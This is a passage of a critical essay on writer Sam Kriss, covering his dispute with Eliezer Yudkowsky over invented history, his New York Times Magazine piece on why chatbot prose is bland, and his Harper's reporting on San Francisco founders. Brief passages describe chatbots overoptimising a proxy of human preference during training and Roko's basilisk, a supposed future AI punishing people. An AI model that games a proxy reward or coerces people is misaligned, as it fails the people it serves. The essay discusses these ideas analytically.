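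Like Kriss, Yudkowsky mixes fact and invention, but he tells readers which is which. He wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of more than 600,000 words in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic, and told its readers that the science in it was real.

The rationalists also have their own Isotimian heresy. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. By that reasoning, hearing the idea is enough to put a person in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made the idea famous as Roko's basilisk. Whether or not Kriss had the basilisk in mind, his courtroom is a good joke about how hard it is to police an idea that nobody is allowed to hear.

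Kriss replied on 27 July with "Against truth", subtitled "Also against rationalism, utilitarianism, AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky in particular". Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is on the list because many rationalists take it unusually literally. In another 2007 post, Yudkowsky asked whether it would be better to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. He chose the torture, reasoning that enough specks must add up to something worse.

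Yudkowsky had asked for a label, but in part of his reply Kriss insisted that Clung was real and cited two scholars he had also invented, Blaire G. Smellowicz and Ander van der Gunk. The joke is that the citations are worthless as evidence, and they are a good way to annoy somebody who has complained about false information.

According to Lambert, the argument behind the joke is that no way of writing is neutral. The rationalists treat prose as a neutral container for ideas, so they think a writer should say what he means as plainly as possible. Kriss holds that ideas can't be separated from the form, because the form produces them. Lambert adds that Yudkowsky and Yarvin are unknowingly repeating the identity politics of the 2010s, which also made sincerity the purpose of writing and treated any technique that threatened it as fraud.

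### What a label would change

Kriss has a good case that plain rationalist prose isn't neutral, and some of the support comes from close to the rationalists. Asterisk's *rat traps* treats rationalist writing as a literary genre that grew out of the comments on the blog Overcoming Bias in the late 2000s and moved to LessWrong in 2009. If it is a genre, it has habits and blind spots like any other.

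But Yudkowsky's objection requires only that readers be able to tell when a writer is claiming that something happened, not that prose be neutral. His own dust specks are fiction, but they mislead nobody because the post presents them as a supposition. Kriss could have written an ordinary thought experiment by starting with "suppose there were a law that nobody could know", but he wrote that there had been such a law. If form can't be separated from content, his defence is even weaker, because the form of a history essay, with its dates and archbishops, is itself a way of claiming that these things took place. Yudkowsky could also accept Kriss's insincerity and still want to know whether there was a trial, so Lambert is wrong to think that sincerity is the issue.

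Some readers do misread these essays, or at least can't tell which parts are true. In *before i reach my enemy bring me some heads*, a discussion of another Kriss essay on the forum Tildes, one reader warned the others to verify any fact they cared about, adding that the same warning applies to AI, though Kriss writes better. Another, who had never heard of Kriss and so had no particular reason to doubt him, found the essay meaningful and "even historically accurate", which it may have been.

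Experimental evidence also poses problems for both sides. In 2006 the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students short stories containing false facts, then tested their general knowledge. The students repeated some of the falsehoods, even when they had been warned that the stories contained errors. They repeated somewhat fewer when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error. So Yudkowsky is right that invented facts stick, but a general warning may do little to prevent it. He wanted a label at the exact point where the fiction begins, which might work better.

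Kriss had warned his readers in general terms. *After the internet* quotes an early statement of his aims, in which he says he is bored with opinion writing and wants to revive older forms, among them "ludibria, pseudepigrapha, quodlibets". A ludibrium is a learned hoax, and a pseudepigraphon is a text written under a false name, so anyone who looked the words up could expect both from him. But many of his readers follow a shared link to a single essay and never see the statement.

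Believing in Clung does nobody much harm. The greater loss is on the other side of the line.

A reader who finds out that the Earl of Craven never existed has to wonder about the Poro too, and about Kriss's report, taken from Harley, that a man who wanted the highest rank had to kill and eat his own son. Worse, they may start to doubt the passage about Starmer, which is the essay's strongest political point and works only if it is true. Velcro City's *Zohran's nonbinary praetorians*, a blog post about his later reporting for Harper's, says that because he mixes modes on the newsletter, it is also harder to tell how far he has fictionalised the people he meets elsewhere.

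The best defence of the Clung story rests on the subject of this particular essay rather than on a theory of all writing. The essay is about speech that nobody can safely claim as their own, and it opens with Kriss making statements while denying that he makes them. By the time Clung appears, an attentive reader has had some practice in not taking Kriss's word. The trial then puts that reader in roughly the position of the court, which has to judge a doctrine without being able to find out what it is. Labelling the story as invented would spoil this effect, which is a good reason not to label it here. The same reason wouldn't excuse an invented economist in an essay about population, where readers may want to know what people once thought.

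### Bad, and therefore good

The front page lists one more post that summer, "The whispering ones" of 13 August, subtitled "An epilogue". If it was an epilogue to the quarrel, Kriss didn't count it as a second attack, because his September list has only one take on rationalism, which is that it is bad and therefore good. Elsewhere in the September post, he describes "Against truth" as a polemic making fun of some online nerds.

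The line is a joke, but the affection in it seems real. The rationalists are a small group with strange doctrines and frightening thought experiments, much like the sects Kriss enjoys inventing. One of the posts he never wrote that year was "Why I am a Zizian", a reference to a group on the fringe of the rationalist movement that American authorities have linked to several killings. He imagined a companion piece investigating a murder cult founded by the niche online writer Sam Kriss.

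Some people had placed Kriss in a "New Romanticism", a revolt of feeling against cold reason, but he planned an essay rejecting the label. He wrote that Romantics defend the inner life against objective fact, whereas the trouble now is that a very objective technical system traps people inside their own increasingly deranged heads. He said he wasn't much interested in inner life anyway and preferred deserts, deep seas and the sun. His quarrel with the rationalists is therefore about more than temperament, because he thinks the technical system they admire for its objectivity is producing the delusions.

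The same post contains a parody of their forecasts. Kriss noticed that his subscribers had roughly doubled in a year and extended the curve. At that rate he would have a billion readers by Christmas 2039 and 1.68 trillion by 2050, about fourteen times the number of people who have ever lived, so he concluded that humanity was going to meet aliens. The arithmetic is correct, but growth turned out to be linear. Borrowing the language of people who expect AI to improve itself, he reported that the feedback loop had not reached "full exponential takeoff". The parody is a good argument against trusting a curve merely because it has gone up so far. It doesn't address the forecasters' main reason for expecting the curve to continue, which is that AI can help to build better AI, whereas subscribers don't help to write the newsletter.

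## Reporting on AI for The New York Times Magazine and Harper's

The quarrel with Yudkowsky took place on Substack, among people who already had strong opinions about AI. Over the next few months Kriss wrote about AI for two magazines with a broader readership, The New York Times Magazine and Harper's, which had published his essay on Girard in 2023. Both pieces are full of jokes, but most are about things he had counted or people he had met.

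### The tickling Simpsons

"Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?" appeared in The New York Times Magazine on 3 December 2025. Kriss, who had already written as a bat and as a zombie, opens it in the voice of a chatbot, a voice many of his readers heard every day at work. In the first paragraph, reprinted in a bilingual guide of the same title for Chinese readers, a new literary voice sounds "in the quiet hum of our digital era" and its author turns out to be a ghost. A tapestry and the verb "delve" soon follow.

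He then analyzed the style, noting that chatbots overuse groups of three and the pattern "it's not X, it's Y". They name the heroine of a science-fiction story Elara Voss and the hero Kael. In excerpts reprinted in the blog post *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025), Kriss reports that Amazon now sells hundreds of self-published books featuring an Elara or Elena Voss, and that there were none before 2023.

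His best evidence is the rise of the word "delves". In 2022 it appeared in about one in every 10,000 abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. By 2024 its use had risen by 2,700 per cent, to about one abstract in 360. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), found a rise of the same size and estimated that at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model.

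The evidence that chatbots overuse words about ghosts and quietness is weaker. Kriss found seven such words in a story of about 1,100 words that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published to show off a new model. Altman had asked for a story about AI and grief, and a human writer given the same prompt might well have used "ghosts" and "echo". Kriss's own tests gave better evidence. He asked for a story about a party, which ought to be loud, and got one with a "soft hum of distant conversation". An essay about pebbles used "quiet" ten times in 759 words.

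Kriss blamed overfitting. A machine-learning model overfits when it follows its training examples so closely that it learns their accidents along with the pattern behind them, so it makes few errors on those examples but many on new ones. As an example, Kriss described asking ChatGPT, shortly after its launch, for an extremely funny episode of *The Simpsons* with lots of jokes. In its script, Homer tickles Bart, Bart tickles Lisa and Lisa tickles Marge, and they laugh. Kriss guessed that the model had connected jokes with laughter and laughter with tickling, and so treated tickling as a kind of joke. He thought chatbots still wrote nearly everything this way, constantly calling things subtle and shadowy because good writing is subtle, and comparing things to tapestries because it is also complex.

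This describes the prose well, but "overfitting" is a loose name for the problem. ChatGPT can't have copied the tickling too closely from its examples, since very few comedy scripts consist of it. Engineers would more likely call the problem overoptimisation, which means pursuing a substitute for the real goal until further gains on the substitute no longer bring the goal closer. Chatbots are especially prone to this in the later stage of training, when people compare pairs of answers and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A reader may like the quiet hum in a single story, but it becomes a problem when millions of people get stories with the same hum.

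The later stage may also explain chatbots' use of "delve". The PubMed figures show that scientists use chatbots, but not where chatbots got the word. Alex Hern pointed out in The Guardian in 2024 that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that many of the people AI companies hire to rate answers are in Africa.

### A plateful of blue water

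Kriss's second explanation was that AI has never experienced anything. He quoted Virginia Woolf's description in *To the Lighthouse* of a view over the sea, "the great plateful of blue water", and argued that no AI could have written it, because none has looked at a wide view or sat down hungry to a large meal. Without senses, a chatbot attaches sensory words to abstractions. In Altman's story, Thursday tastes of "almost-Friday", sorrow tastes of metal and mourning is blue.

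This explanation doesn't account for Kriss's view that earlier models were better. Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), a recommendation of the piece, quotes him saying that GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, once had a "strange, brilliant, impressively deadpan sense of humor" and would break off mid-response to produce something else. The early models had never seen the sea either, so if they were funny and their successors aren't, the likelier cause is that companies later trained the models to stay on the subject and be agreeable. Some of the early humour also came from people posting only the funny answers.

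The journalist Max Read came to a similar view in his newsletter post *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* He admired the piece but suspected that chatbots describe grief as having a taste because the effect is easy to produce and impresses people who are skimming. He also doubted that anyone yet knows whether a language model can write well, because no company has really tried to build one that does. He drew on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that the obstacles are as much economic as technical, since companies won't give up any ability in mathematics or coding for better prose. Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than other models but which OpenAI soon withdrew because it was slow and expensive.

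Read compared the chatbot's voice to the short items at the front of a magazine, which overworked editors wrote quickly in a smooth, knowing tone that was never quite funny. Good writing takes time and money, and there usually isn't enough demand to pay for it, whether a person or a machine writes it. This is more persuasive than Kriss's argument about the sea because it explains why the prose is bland in this particular way. It also allows that a company with different customers could do better.

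One of Read's commenters suggested raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, and thought nobody had tried this with creative writing. Max Peeperkorn and colleagues had already tested it in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that higher temperatures made stories only slightly more novel and rather more incoherent. Predictable word choice is therefore probably a small part of the problem.

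At The Common Reader, the critic Henry Oliver's newsletter, readers argued about whether Kriss's opposition to AI was "unliterary". One thought it reopened an old debate about authenticity that applies just as much to human writers. Another answered that literature values many perspectives and that an AI system doesn't have one, even if its prose fools many people. That objection is stronger than Kriss's because it would still apply if the prose became good. But it is hard to reconcile with his own 2017 essay, which argued that the "I" on the page guarantees nothing about the person behind it. A reader who accepts this can't tell from the text whether a perspective is missing.

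Jim Shimabukuro (2025) asked Claude, Anthropic's model, whether AI could learn to avoid the habits Kriss had listed. Claude said that AI absolutely could, and that the habits "aren't fundamental limitations of the technology—they're artifacts" of training. Claude was probably right, but its answer used an em dash and the "it's not X, it's Y" pattern.

Kriss has also written an essay whose title threatens to kill people in their homes if they let AI do their writing. Professor Synapse's *by AI* is a reply to it. Its author lets AI write most of their essays and stories, and tells subscribers to assume this, but wrote the reply without AI.

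### Agency in San Francisco

"Child's Play" appeared in the March 2026 issue of Harper's, with the subtitle "Tech's new generation and the end of thinking". Kriss had visited San Francisco the previous September. In an interview with Will Stephenson for Harper's, he said that vibe coding had prompted the story, together with a "deep sense of personal inadequacy". He also said that getting access to people was easy, although he had spent part of that summer mocking the rationalists. Velcro City compares him to Hunter Thompson, the American reporter who mixed a good deal of invention into his journalism, and suggests that Kriss's reputation now helps him get access more often than it hinders him. Several of the people he met also had a practical reason to let him in, since they made their living by attracting attention.

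One was Roy Lee, the founder of Cluely. As a student at Columbia University, Lee had built a tool that gave programmers answers during job interviews, and Cluely's early slogan invited people to cheat on everything. Kriss found the product less alarming than its reputation. In a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *Seeds, Scribes, and Jeremiahs* (2026), he calls it a "janky, glitching interface" for ChatGPT and other models, meant for office workers in their thirties with dull jobs. Kriss also jokes that investors admired Lee for his initiative when he had made software that tells other people what to do. The technology news site The Information found the piece "very colorful" and highlighted its detail that Lee's parents had started a business preparing students for college.

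Eric Zhu had recently turned eighteen. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'*, a digest of the piece with readers' comments, repeats Zhu's story of running a business from a school bathroom. He told a counsellor that he had prostate trouble, bought hall passes from drug dealers and took video calls in the bathroom, including one with a US senator. He went on to manage a $20 million venture-capital fund. The police once raided the bathroom looking for the dealers while he was talking to an investor. The school eventually threw him out. Zhu told Kriss that he had mostly been bored and that anyone could do the same.

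This sounds like something from the cereal café, and much of it rests on Zhu's word, but Kriss hardly needed to invent anything. Zhu is a real person who also founded a company that stages sperm races, and Harper's employs fact-checkers.

The third was a man who calls himself Donald Boat online. Boat had pestered Altman on X until Altman bought him a gaming computer. Other people then began sending him things simply because Altman had, and Kriss called the episode "a brutally simplified miniature of the entire VC economy". It would also have suited the Girard essay, because the donors were copying a rich man's choice. Boat told Kriss that he didn't use the computer, thought video games were a waste of time, and had spent the money from his fame on Oasis tickets.

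Kriss concluded from these meetings that investors had stopped rewarding intelligence or any particular skill and now rewarded "agency", which in San Francisco means doing things without waiting for permission. As far as he could tell, having agency mostly meant chasing attention online.

He was right about these three, but they are a poor sample of the industry because a visiting reporter hears about the founders who seek attention. Expertise in AI was better paid than ever. That same summer, Meta was offering some AI researchers more than $100 million each, and The New York Times reported that one of them, the twenty-four-year-old Matt Deitke, had accepted about $250 million over four years. Kriss's conclusion applies best to young founders looking for their first investment, because investors can count their followers more easily than they can judge their skills.

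### The permanent underclass

The young founders also had a reason to hurry. People in San Francisco talk, only half joking, about a "permanent underclass". Today a person who owns nothing can still earn a living and perhaps rise, because employers need workers. If AI could do every job more cheaply, employers would no longer need them. The people who already owned the AI companies would keep the gains and everyone else would be stuck, so on this view anyone who wants to be rich has only a few years left to do it.

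The argument holds only if AI replaces almost all human work and governments never tax its owners and share out the proceeds. Voters might not accept the second condition. Even if both conditions were met, the belief in agency wouldn't follow, because an AI that could outthink everyone could presumably also persistently pursue investors.

Kriss described this outlook partly as though he shared it. He wrote that superhuman AI would make individual intelligence meaningless, and that anyone whose work involves thought would be "meat for the coltan mines". In ramimac's *Child's Play* (2026), a discussion of the piece on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader had been enjoying the article until that passage and warned students not to let such people discourage them. Another explained that Kriss was describing the mood of the city, and the first admitted feeling a bit foolish. Kriss had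 confused this reader by slipping into somebody else's voice without saying so, as he has done since the blog, rather than with facts that might mislead, like those about Laurentius Clung.

### Dinner with Scott Alexander

Kriss also had dinner with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, is one of the most widely read among rationalists. Kriss thought Alexander would have "a very easy time starting a suicide cult". Alexander told him that, in theory, rationalists hate the AI companies and think they may be destroying the world. Kriss replied in the article that, in practice, the whole industry had grown out of the blog's comment section. Alexander himself said that many of the founders had decided to build superintelligence because they trusted nobody else with it.

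The comment section can't have produced the whole industry, since DeepMind was founded in 2010, three years before Alexander started Slate Star Codex, his first well-known blog. But two of DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute held in 2010. Pointing to this connection was a much better criticism of the rationalists than anything about their prose style, because it concerned what their warnings had led people to do.

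His summary of what they believe is less reliable. In the passage that Delight Springs (2026) quotes, he says they reject every established way of finding things out and rebuild human knowledge with Bayes's theorem. The theorem is a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. If someone gives rain a one-in-five chance, or odds of one to four, and then sees clouds that are three times as common before rain as before dry weather, the odds become three to four, or about 43 per cent. The calculation needs the original one in five, which has to come from what the person already knows, so a follower of Bayes can't start from scratch.

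Kriss also wrote that the rationalists discovered the danger of AI in the mid-2000s, once they had the theorem, but the worry came first. Yudkowsky was already worried about AI in the early 2000s, and he wrote his essays on reasoning partly so that people would take the danger seriously.

Alexander objected to the same summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. The magazine's fact-checker had asked him whether it was true, and he had emphatically said no, but the magazine printed it anyway. He also had a smaller complaint that Kriss had called Alexander's dinner guests "acolytes", when they were friends and, in one case, his wife. Another was that Kriss had shown him fetching crackers and muttering, apparently to nobody, that he would open them "so you will have crackers and be happy". Alexander was almost sure he had been talking to his two-year-old, but noted in an update that Kriss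 remembered it differently. The word "you" suggests that Alexander was talking to somebody, though possibly a guest.

Still, Alexander called the piece "basically fine" and said that most of his corrections concerned emphasis. When his readers took this as a condemnation, he added on 2 March, in a note preserved in Scene Wiki's *Publications*, that he had liked it and that nobody should get angry on his behalf. His reaction was much milder than Yudkowsky's earlier anger about a fictional theologian.

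### A dark age, and a doubt about coding

Programmers mostly liked the piece. About two hours after someone posted it on Hacker News, it had 75 comments, according to frontpage, a site that lists the forum's stories. The first commenter argued that a civilisation can survive a lot of hype but not "a steady erosion of mastery", since somebody has to keep the power grid running. Another reader feared a kind of dark age. Kriss shared that fear, and told Stephenson that the loss of expertise could cause one.

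Others in the thread were less gloomy. One pointed out that engineers had learned to build the grid without a master plan, through boiler explosions and burnt towns. A former Microsoft employee said that many colleagues had been as good as the best people ever to work there. The most useful comment came from a programmer who earned far more for maintaining an investor-funded website that worked half the time than a friend did for looking after a bank's mainframe. This supports Kriss's point about who gets rewarded, but the bank's system was still running. A dark age would also require people to stop learning such work, and neither the article nor the thread offers much evidence that they have.

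On Slashdot, one reader complained that a magazine writer who had never run a lemonade stand was lecturing successful people. Another replied that he was absolutely correct. A third saw the arrival of school dropouts as the last stage before the bubble burst. The blog Velcro City was more careful, and admitted to believing in Kriss's founders mainly because they confirmed the blogger's prejudices.

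Kriss also told Stephenson that AI prose was still bad and that some claims about AI coding deserved doubt. The article went further and said that AI progress was hitting a wall in September 2025. Alexander, who had explained some of the difficulties with AI agents to Kriss, was anxious that readers not think he agreed.

AI progress had not stalled. The evaluation group METR measures it by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In August 2025, the month before Kriss's visit, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5 at a little over two hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and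 optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. General doubt about AI coding is no longer reasonable, though a company would still want someone who could tell when a model had failed, since it fails on half the tasks of the measured length.

Kriss had half expected this, and conceded in the interview that events often overtake people who criticise AI. His complaint about prose may last longer, because a computer can check whether a program works but not whether a joke is funny. However, he had already admitted in the New York Times Magazine piece that newer models no longer answer a request for jokes with tickling, though he maintained that they still couldn't write a funny episode of *The Simpsons*.
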